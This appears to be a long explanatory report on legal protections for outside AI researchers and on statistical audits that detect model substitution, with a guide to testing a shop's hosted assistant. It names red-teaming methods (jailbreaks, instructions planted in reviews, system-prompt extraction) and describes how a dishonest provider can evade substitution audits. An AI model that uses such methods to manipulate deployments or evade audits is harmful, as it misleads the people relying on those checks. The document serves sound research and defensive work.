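HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. According to HackerOne's press release, a company that adopts it promises not to sue the researcher, to waive conflicting terms, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. Once a company has opted in, it can't switch the protection off without going through HackerOne's staff.

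HackerOne's guidance addresses a weakness of many earlier promises, which let the company alone decide whether research was in good faith. Anthropic's policy, for instance, reserves "final and sole discretion" on this. Under HackerOne's guidance, the company and the researcher should try to agree, and look to common practice in security research if they can't. The company also can't remove the protection retroactively after a disagreement. Researchers should ask about borderline methods before using them.

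When HackerOne announced the safe harbor, it named Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers but didn't identify any company that had adopted the protection, so being on the customer list doesn't show that a company offers it. A researcher can check for a badge on the company's HackerOne page.

She should also check the program's scope, because adopting the safe harbor doesn't change it. The shop could display the badge and still list only its website and payment system as open to testing.

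The shop's adoption wouldn't bind the vendor, but the promise to support the researcher is still useful. The shop can confirm in writing that it authorized her, which matters under the Justice Department's charging policy and, if the shop operates the relevant computer, under the copyright exemption for security research. HackerOne's announcement doesn't commit the shop to paying her lawyers.

The shop may have its own reason to adopt a clear statement of authorization. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, and HackerOne argues that such a statement may help a company show that a researcher's access was not a reportable data breach.

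### The safe-harbor proposal of 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the developer would not sue good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or Section 1201, and would waive terms that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. The second promise is necessary because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

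Both promises would cover security flaws and any behavior that the developer's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

An obvious objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. For the legal promise, Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what people had done, judged afterwards. Someone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would get none. The technical promise is harder to design, since a company has to decide about an account while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. They suggested two methods:

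- Review in advance. Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them access through the institution's own API keys. The institution would answer for any misuse.
- Review afterwards. A suspended researcher could appeal through a process with published criteria, ideally with independent reviewers.

They acknowledged that advance review could fail if developers accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

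The proposal included a survey of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had some kind of researcher access program. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. Meta and Anthropic promised not to sue over security research, but the promise covered no other research, and each company decided for itself what counted as good faith. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its promise after reading an early draft of the proposal, although it remained unclear what that included.

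More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbor that month, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that, as of February 2025, no major developer had yet offered comprehensive protection. Since then, Google has opened a separate bounty program for AI flaws, OpenAI has opened a public bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws, and HackerOne has written a standard legal promise that any of its customers can adopt.

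There has been less progress on the technical safe harbor. HackerOne's announced commitments do not include keeping an account open or restoring it. Google's early 2025 rules advised researchers to create a separate account for testing, because it couldn't guarantee that they would get a disabled account back.

The proposal also dealt with developers that run their own services, where one company can make both promises. In the shop's case, the vendor can't make the technical promise because the researcher's account belongs to the shop.

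### The clauses of a joint permission

In practice, the shop could get the vendor's written approval for a test of this particular assistant and attach it to its own agreement with the researcher. If the two documents use different definitions or dates, she has to follow the stricter one each time. A single text that both companies sign is better, and it should settle at least the following:

- Assets. The text should list the chat window, the test accounts, the refund form and the review pages, and name the exact model version. If the cloud company's servers or filters are part of the test, the cloud company should sign too.
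- Methods. "Red-teaming" is too vague. The companies should say whether she may use jailbreaks, plant instructions in reviews, give false names or try to extract the system prompt. For the system prompt, the permission has to come from whoever wrote it.
- Rate and cost. The shop pays for every prompt, so the text needs a daily limit, a spending cap and a rule about who pays. A few hundred prompts a day in quiet hours would be enough for the refund study.
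- User data. She should use only her own accounts and invented orders. Under the model clause from Longpre and colleagues, a researcher who comes across someone else's data stops testing, reports it immediately and deletes all copies.
- Disclosure. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw before it gives written notice. To Anthropic, the shop is a third party, so a researcher following this rule couldn't immediately warn the business whose customers were at risk. The joint text should let her tell both companies at once and set one date for publication.
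- Contacts. Each company should name someone who can answer questions during the test and tell security staff not to block her, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
- Legal promises. GitHub has a useful model for this clause. It treats research under its bounty program as authorized under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. It also won't give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission, which matters when the shop forwards her report to the vendor. Both companies should make these promises, and the shop should add that it will restore her account if an automatic system closes it.

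If a small shop finds all this excessive for a few dozen questions, a short email from each company would be reasonable. Each email should still cover methods, user data and publication, where misunderstandings are likely to do the most harm.

### Proposals to protect testing by law

Voluntary promises protect researchers only where companies make them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) therefore called for government action, noting that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

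*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a statutory safe harbor that would protect researchers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. It also recommends that, before any law passes, AI companies make similar commitments by contract, explicitly permitting testing and promising not to retaliate.

These proposals were written mainly with AI developers in mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, for example, describes evaluators as needing "permission from developers". A law that bound only developers would protect the researcher from the vendor but leave the shop free to sue her or close her account. To be useful for testing hosted instances, a safe harbor would have to bind any company that offers the AI system to users.

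### Whose consent the law should require

A law could make the researcher get the vendor's consent, the host's consent or neither.

The argument for vendor consent is that a flaw in the weights may affect every business that uses the model. A jailbreak found at the shop might also work at a bank. The vendor can check how far the problem extends and fix it before anyone publishes it. The vendor can also label the researcher's traffic so that its staff don't mistake her for an attacker. But requiring consent would let the vendor block tests of the shop's reviews and refund form, which the vendor may know nothing about. The requirement would also be impractical when the researcher doesn't know who the vendor is.

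The case for requiring consent from the host, here a shop, is stronger because the shop pays for the prompts, is responsible for its customers' data and loses money if the assistant issues refunds by mistake. It can also make the test safer by providing a test account. But the shop has the most to lose from a finding that it treats customers unequally. Asking for permission could also spoil the result, because a shop that knows when the refund study will take place could adjust the assistant beforehand.

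That is the best argument for a right to test without anyone's consent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives three others: outside evaluation can draw on thousands of people, backgrounds that developers' staff lack, and evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer. A company that can refuse any test can undermine all three advantages.

The right would need limits. Belgium's law lets security researchers test systems without the owner's invitation, but they may do no more than necessary. A similar rule for AI could allow modest numbers of prompts from the researcher's own accounts and require the host's consent for tests involving heavy traffic, real refunds or other people's data. Opponents could object that a shop can't verify any of this during the test. That objection has some force against requiring the shop to keep accounts open, but much less against protecting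 researchers from lawsuits, since a court could examine afterwards what they did.

### Whether the new AI laws reach the shop's assistant

Several recent laws require AI companies to assess or disclose risks, but they mostly apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. A shop that only licenses a model, or a cloud company that only runs other companies' models, has no duties under this law because it hasn't trained a model.

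SB 53 also addresses much larger harms than the researcher is looking for. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law protects certain employees who report such dangers, but has no safe harbor for outside researchers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit of the vendor could reveal weaknesses the shop has inherited. But the law does not require an audit of the shop or give an uninvited researcher a right to conduct one.

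The EU's AI Act covers more of the supply chain, but its heaviest testing duties for general-purpose models fall on the developers of the most powerful ones. Longpre and colleagues note that these developers must describe their adversarial testing, internal or external, to the authorities. Those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, but these promises don't bind a shop that uses one of the models.

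The Act gives some duties to businesses that build on a model. A shop that offers an assistant under its own name may count as the provider of an AI system, and customers must then be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. The detailed testing rules for whole systems apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit, and not to answering questions about cleaning products. If the shop used its assistant to decide which customers could pay later, the Act would require much more testing of that instance, but the companies and regulators would do that testing, and the researcher would still need permission.

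## Checking which model an instance is running

A joint permission can name an exact model version, but the shop's assistant may not be running that version. The shop knows only the name on its bill from the cloud company. Researchers call it model substitution when a company serves a different or altered model under the advertised name. A company may do this to save money, or because the right model is overloaded and its system sends requests to another one. The researcher testing the assistant could then report a flaw to a vendor whose model didn't cause it.

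### Asking the assistant what it is

Asking an assistant which model it is proves little, because a model produces its own name the way it produces any other text, from its training and its instructions. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several ways the answer can be wrong, such as giving another model's name or crediting the wrong company. In *STEMMA* (2026), most of the models that claimed the wrong maker named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An assistant that says it is Claude may therefore be a different model.

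A model's answer about its identity can also depend on the interface. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o consistently corrected researchers who addressed it as Claude or Gemini. When they used the API, an ostensibly identical model gave confused answers, particularly when they asked which version of Claude it was.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked ordinary and quantized versions of four open-weight models identity questions, 500 times each. The models gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked about size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were reliable. A system prompt saying the model was Meta's Llama usually changed the answer, though a few replies contradicted the prompt. A shop that gives its assistant its own name may change the answer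 in much the same way, without intending to deceive.

### What the better tests need

Better tests compare the instance with a reference deployment, which is a copy of the model whose identity and settings the tester knows. They need different kinds of access:

- Text only. The tester sends the same prompts to the instance and to a trusted source, such as the vendor's own API, and compares the answers. This can work for closed models.
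- Text and a local copy of the weights. The tester runs the model herself and calculates how likely it was to write each answer. This requires an open-weight model.
- Token probabilities. Some APIs report how probable the model considered each token. In March 2025, by Cai and colleagues' count, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A customer's chat window normally doesn't show them either.
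- The provider's cooperation. The company running the model shares its random seed, some of the model's internal numbers or a certificate from its hardware.

Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but the same weights gave slightly different probabilities on different chips and with different serving software.

Any of these tests can wrongly flag an instance running the claimed model, or miss a real substitution. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it makes the first mistake, and its power is how often it catches a real substitution. Both matter, because a test that flagged every instance would have perfect power but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

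### Comparing two sets of answers

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest copies will give different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They measured the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token, and then calculated:

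MMD = E k(r, r′) + E k(a, a′) − 2 E k(r, a)

Here r and r′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, a and a′ are two answers from the instance, and E means the average over many such pairs. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from random variation. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two instance answers also match at 20, and a reference answer and an instance answer match at 14. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

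To find out whether an MMD of 12 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, she concludes that the sets differ. This limits false alarms to about 5%.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues found that the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test detected every swap between models of different families, but only about three quarters of swaps between close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

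In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, counting each company's version of each model as one endpoint. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision and flagged 11 endpoints. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The results are over two years old, so they are weak evidence about these companies today.

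The MMD test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause, which can be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran it on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it flagged the endpoint every time. The service was dropping a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

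### Ranking each answer against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues' own test is less sensitive to formatting, but it needs a local copy of the weights. The tester sends each prompt to the instance once and generates 100 answers to it on her own copy. At each step, the local copy can list all possible next tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' positions in those lists, so unusual wording gets a higher score. She then calculates where the instance's answer ranks:

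r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the instance runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the values of r should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the instance often produces words that the claimed model would rarely use.

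The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the values are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The tester sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest, where rᵢ is the i-th lowest. If the ranks were evenly spaced, rᵢ would equal (2i − 1)/(2n). She flags the instance if chance alone would produce an ω² at least this large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average power was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three small models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies, which is hardly better than the false-alarm limit. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak the model, with an average power of at least 86%.

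When genuine copies of the model ran on a different kind of chip, the rank test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, both above the nominal 5% limit on false alarms.

### Allowing for honest serving choices

An honest company may choose its own temperature, which controls how random the answers are, add a penalty for repeating words, or insert a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that tries not to confuse such choices with swapping in a different model. The test also needs a local copy of the weights.

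The tester feeds each answer from the instance into the local copy. For each token she calculates its surprisal s, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. She also calculates the surprisal H that she would expect on average at that point, and its variance σ². The score of the whole answer at temperature T is:

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the claimed model's answers usually are. The tester doesn't know the instance's temperature, so she tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This removes a shift shared by all the answers. If a substitute model handles only some of the requests, individual answers will still be unusually surprising after this adjustment, so the tester counts how many have a z above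 3.

To set a threshold for the number of odd answers, the auditor simulates honest audits on her own copy of the model under 16 to 19 settings. For each setting, she finds the count that only 5% of the simulated audits exceed, and she uses the highest of these counts as her threshold. For audits of 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' thresholds were between five and eight odd answers.

They tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, and none was flagged in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute handled 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Older versions of the claimed model were the hardest to detect. In one case, the chance of detection was 33% with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In another, the test almost never detected the older version, even when it answered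 a quarter of the requests.

When the MMD and rank tests were calibrated to accept the same range of honest settings, they had no power against 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues adapted these tests, and their version of the MMD test used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with the usual ten gave the same result. Much of what these tests detect therefore seems to be variation that an honest provider might produce.

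The verdict also depends heavily on the list of honest settings. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition and similar penalties from their list, false alarms on the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one set of conditions.

### How many requests are enough

If the cloud company sends 5% of the shop's requests to a cheaper model, the chance that at least one of 50 answers comes from that model is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the researcher can't see which answers came from the cheaper model, and the real model sometimes writes odd answers too.

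Suppose 5% of requests go to a substitute model, and the test finds 60% of the substitute's answers odd and 1% of the real model's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gives formulas for this situation. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute and a share q of its answers look odd, a tester who sends m requests sees at least one odd answer with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − εq)^m. For 50 requests, that is 78%, or 87% if she also counts the real model's odd answers. An instance that runs only the real model produces at least one odd answer with probability 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the share of the real model's answers that look odd, which gives 39% for 50 requests.

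If she accused the provider after a single odd answer, she would therefore be wrong about nearly two in five honest instances. She can instead require more odd answers before flagging the instance:

| Requests | Odd answers needed | Honest instances flagged | Instances with 5% substitution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 39% | 87% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 200 | 7 | 0.4% | 68% |

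With 50 requests, the tester must either accept many false alarms or miss most substitutions. With 200, she can keep false alarms below 2% and still catch four substitutions in five. If she wants fewer than 1% false alarms, she needs seven odd answers before reporting a substitution, and she catches only 68% of them. She should choose both the number of requests and the false-alarm limit before she sees any answers, because she could get almost any verdict by adjusting them afterwards.

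Zhang, Zhang and Qin's test, IRIS, estimates in advance how many requests are needed. It uses prompts for random digits or coin flips, because models' answers to these are skewed, and each model's are skewed differently. Among commercial models, it typically took about 64 requests to detect 5% substitution, 32 for 10% and 8 for 40%. These figures are for models whose answers differ clearly. When the models' answers are very similar, halving the substituted share roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

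Zhang, Zhang and Qin report an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% in a simulated audit with 80 requests, 30% of which went to a substitute model. The 85% average excludes 54 of 272 pairs of models that were too similar to separate well. The test needs only text and a trusted endpoint, so it also works for closed models. However, a shop's assistant that only discusses products and orders may refuse the test's requests to flip coins.

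*KBF* (2026) describes another text-only test, which uses numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 attempted substitutions and flagged none of 16 honest controls. However, 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flagged one honest endpoint in ten would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

### Sharing the random seed

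If the provider cooperates, the tester can remove most of the randomness. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In *DiFR*, a method from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), the provider and the tester use the same seed, so the tester can work out which token the model should have chosen at each step.

Many serving programs choose a token by taking the model's score ℓ for each candidate, adding random noise g multiplied by the temperature T, and picking the highest total. The tester repeats this on a trusted copy and calculates:

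δ = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c))

Here v is the token the trusted copy picks, c is the token the provider returned, and δ is the margin by which c should have lost to v, or zero if they are the same. The tokens sometimes differ even when the provider runs the claimed model, because different chips round numbers differently, but more than 98% of tokens matched in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments.

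Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly separate 4-bit copies from honest ones within 300 tokens, or a few short answers, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. Detecting compression of the KV cache to 8 bits took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. But for one model, an honest copy running on Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as a copy with a compressed cache did. They left the Hugging Face copy out of their main set of honest copies and wrote that users have to decide which differences they will accept.

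A tester can do a simpler version without the provider's help. She sets the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice, and then replays the answers on a trusted copy of an open-weight model. Both versions require giving the copy exactly the same input. For the shop's assistant, that includes the system prompt and retrieved documents, so she would also need the shop's cooperation.

The provider could also run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is using. Cai and colleagues found that this cut total output by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to adopt the system. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would not need special hardware, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe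 takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights.

### How a provider can defeat the tests

Most of these tests work best on a provider that isn't trying to hide anything. Cai and colleagues examined what a dishonest one could do and found several weaknesses:

- Small changes. Programs trained to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of 8-bit copies did no better than a coin flip. The MMD test had a power below 20% on smaller models.
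- Mixing. When only 20% of the requests went to an 8-bit copy, the MMD test flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one.
- Special treatment of test questions. A provider that recognizes a well-known benchmark or an identity question can send it to the real model and use the cheaper one for everyone else.
- Withheld information. A provider can stop returning token probabilities or keep its temperature secret. It can then blame a poor benchmark score on the temperature.

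Researchers concluded in 2025 that no software test was reliable against a determined provider. The API-TAIL and IRIS results show that later tests are better at detecting mixing, but special treatment of test requests is still a serious problem. A provider could easily notice a burst of requests for random digits, while ordinary questions about lawnmowers would be much harder to pick out. The rank test and API-TAIL have an advantage here because they use ordinary prompts and send each one only once.

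### Resellers that sold other models

The best evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the vendor doesn't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

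The team tested three popular resellers between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for 24 endpoints in all. The researchers used the vendors' own APIs as the reference. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, which sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. They also ran the MMD test and measured accuracy and responses to jailbreaks.

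Eleven of the 24 endpoints looked like a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but differed more than usual from the vendor's version. One reseller's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two resellers sold a DeepSeek reasoning model that resembled DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

These failures are too numerous to be mostly false alarms. On six endpoints that the team set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged those running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, if 24 endpoints all ran the claimed model, fewer than one would fail on average. The MMD test had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

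Individual identifications are less certain. At two resellers, LLMmap identified the advertised GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, which has only nine billion weights. But the accuracy of the resellers' GPT-5 on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues noted that such a small model should have done much worse. LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have switched models between tests.

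The resellers' answers to jailbreak prompts were sometimes less harmful than the official API's and sometimes more harmful. The researchers used another model to score how harmful the answers were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and one type of jailbreak, the official API scored 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67. For GPT-5 mini and another type, the official API scored 0.01 and one reseller 0.05. A red-teamer who used a reseller could therefore judge the vendor's model to be safer or more dangerous than it is.

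A few endpoints passed every check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the official version's identity at all three resellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also matched everywhere, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% through the official API to about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. Higher prices didn't predict better results, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a connection.

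The study excluded documented services such as Azure OpenAI, so its results don't show that nearly half of ordinary cloud endpoints run the wrong model. A shop that buys from a large cloud company faces a much lower risk than one that buys from an anonymous reseller.

### Token Arena's fidelity score

For ordinary commercial services, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, propose a score for how closely an endpoint follows the original. They compare the probabilities that the endpoint and the vendor's own API give to each token, using a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and a temperature of zero. The fidelity score is:

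F = 100 × (1 − KL/Z)

KL is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. An endpoint with a score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful. A score from 95 up to 99.5 means the endpoint has drifted, and a score below 95 means someone has quantized or modified the model.

They applied this to 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, using the version served by Cerebras, a chip company, as the reference. The scores ranged from 91.8 to 100. The thirteen endpoints listed as 16-bit averaged 99.7. The other six, listed as 8-bit or as "Turbo" or "Fast" versions, averaged 92.1 and also scored 9 percentage points lower on a mathematics competition.

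Gao, Wang and Yu present this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization. But the providers had already labeled the six low-scoring endpoints as different versions, so the experiment mainly shows that the score agrees with the labels. The labels may not be entirely reliable, since the study lists Together AI's reference version as 16-bit, whereas Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves this model in a 4-bit format.

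The score is meaningless for a closed model that only its owner serves, because there is nothing independent to compare it with. A customer also couldn't calculate it from a chat window, which doesn't show token probabilities.

### What this means for the shop's assistant

Researchers developed almost all of these tests for APIs, where the tester controls the whole prompt, but in the shop's chat window she controls only part of it. The shop's system prompt, documents and filters also affect the answers and can make the right model look like the wrong one. Mei and colleagues included one endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

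If the model is closed, the tester has no trusted local copy for comparison. She can compare the assistant with the vendor's API, but the vendor may change the API without notice, and she still can't reproduce the shop's hidden instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools an agent chooses instead of the text it writes. That could help with an assistant that looks up orders and starts refunds, but the system prompt may also influence which tools it chooses.

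The shop is in a much better position to run these tests. It can send prompts directly to the cloud company's API, without its own system prompt or documents, and compare the answers with those from the vendor's API or a local copy of the model. Two hundred short prompts cost little, and Mei and colleagues paid less than 16 cents in API charges for each audit. The shop should check the cloud company's terms first, since some providers restrict benchmarking. As part of the joint permission, the researcher could ask the shop to run this check, ideally on the same day as her own tests.

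If the shop won't help, she can still compare the assistant with itself. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can be earlier answers from the same endpoint. She could send the same 25 product questions several times this month and again next month. A clear difference would mean something has changed, though it could be the model, the system prompt or the product manuals. She would at least know not to combine the results from the two months.

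A convincing match doesn't show that the assistant is safe. API-TAIL is designed to accept some 4-bit copies as genuine, and Kaya found that 4-bit copies of small models can respond differently to harmful requests. A test that uses ordinary questions may not include the requests on which two copies differ. The assistant may also run exactly the model named on the bill and still give dangerous advice about bleach because the shop's manual is wrong.

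## Running the test, tracing a failure to its cause and reporting it

The researcher now has permission to test the shop's assistant, or has decided to send only ordinary customer questions. She wants to know whether it gives dangerous advice about cleaning products more often than the vendor's own service does. To find out, she has to send both the same questions, grade the answers fairly and collect enough of them to rule out chance.

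She won't find an official procedure for this. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in early 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover red-teaming or tests of AI agents that use tools, and she may need both for the shop's assistant. But several research teams compared chat products with the vendors' APIs in 2026, and an outside tester can copy much of what they did.

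### Setting up the comparison

The researcher should write down her question, her prompts and her definition of a harmful answer before she sends anything. Otherwise she may unintentionally adjust the definition to suit the answers. For the bleach test, an answer could count as harmful if it tells a customer to mix two products whose labels warn against it, or omits that warning when the customer asks about mixing them.

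A rule from a product label is easier to defend than the researcher's own opinion. In their study of replies about an injury, Lee and colleagues similarly used British clinical guidance to decide that a good reply should recommend medical care. They also decided in advance how to classify borderline wording, counting "Shouldn't you see a doctor?" as a recommendation but not "do you need to see a doctor?"

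The prompts should resemble what customers ask, in roughly the same proportions. If the researcher uses only her hardest questions, she can still compare the two systems, but the results won't show how often customers get bad advice.

For each answer, she records the full text, the date and time, the account type, her region and any version name on the screen, though there often won't be one. Of the seven vendors in Abraham and Bucknall's study that ran both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. She should also use a new account with no order history, since the assistant may adapt its answers to past purchases.

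The reference deployment should normally be the vendor's own API, set to the dated version listed on the shop's bill. An unofficial reseller is a bad choice, because Zhang and colleagues often found signs that the model supplied was not the one advertised. For some models, the hosting company Replicate is a good alternative. It identifies each version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return to the same copy later. She should check the terms first, because six of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall studied have clauses that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

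She then sends every prompt to both systems over the same few days, in random order, and starts a new conversation each time. If she tested the vendor's service on Monday and the shop's assistant on Friday, she could mistake the effect of a Wednesday update for a difference between the two systems.

The tester also needs to repeat at least some prompts, because the same system can give different answers to the same question. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each, with and without web search, and collected all 4,812 answers within a week. On the bias questions without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time when both came from the API, 10.0% when both came from ChatGPT, and 13.0% when one came from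 each. Most of that 13.0% is therefore ordinary variation, and only the excess over the other two rates suggests a difference between ChatGPT and the API.

Refusals also varied between runs. Only four questions were refused at all, and none was refused in all three runs, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a guardrail works.

The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which system wrote them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), two people checked a sample of the automated grades. They saw the prompt, the answer and the grading rules, but not the model's name or whether the answer came from an API.

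Even with the label removed, graders may be able to tell which system wrote an answer. On the safety questions without search in Encarnación and colleagues' study, 39.1% of the API answers gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's, a difference a grader could soon learn to spot. The researcher should at least delete the shop's name, greetings and links, and afterwards ask the graders to guess where each answer came from. If they usually guess correctly, she should say so in her results.

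Two graders are better than one because graders often disagree. When two research assistants graded the same ChatGPT conversations for Kirgis and colleagues, the correlation between their turn-by-turn scores was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Dangerous advice about bleach should be easier to recognize than flattery, but she will still need a third person to settle some disagreements.

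### Protecting customers and the shop's money

Planting an instruction in a product review, unlike asking about bleach, could affect other customers, because the assistant may read the review when one of them asks about the same product. The researcher should do this only on a test product that the shop has hidden from customers, and delete the review afterwards. If the shop won't provide a test product, she should leave this test out.

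For the refund study, she uses invented orders and records what the assistant offers without accepting it. If the assistant can issue a refund without asking for confirmation, the shop has to put the payment system in test mode first. It should also mark the orders as tests so nobody in the warehouse packs them. To look for data leaks, she puts a made-up address in a second account of her own. If a stranger's data appears anyway, she stops and reports it.

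She can keep the shop's computing costs down by doing the exploratory work on the reference deployment at her own expense. She can remove confusing questions there and test her grading rules on 20 or 30 answers. She then sends the shop only the final set of prompts.

She shouldn't copy everything the academic studies did. Encarnación and colleagues used automated browsers and rotating proxies, which make requests appear to come from different internet addresses. A researcher doesn't need proxies if she has the shop's permission, and using them without it could look like an attempt to avoid a ban.

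### An invented example: 2% against 6%

Suppose the vendor's service gives harmful answers to 2% of the researcher's prompts and the shop's assistant to 6%. If she sends 50 prompts to each, she would expect one harmful answer from the vendor's service and three from the shop's assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

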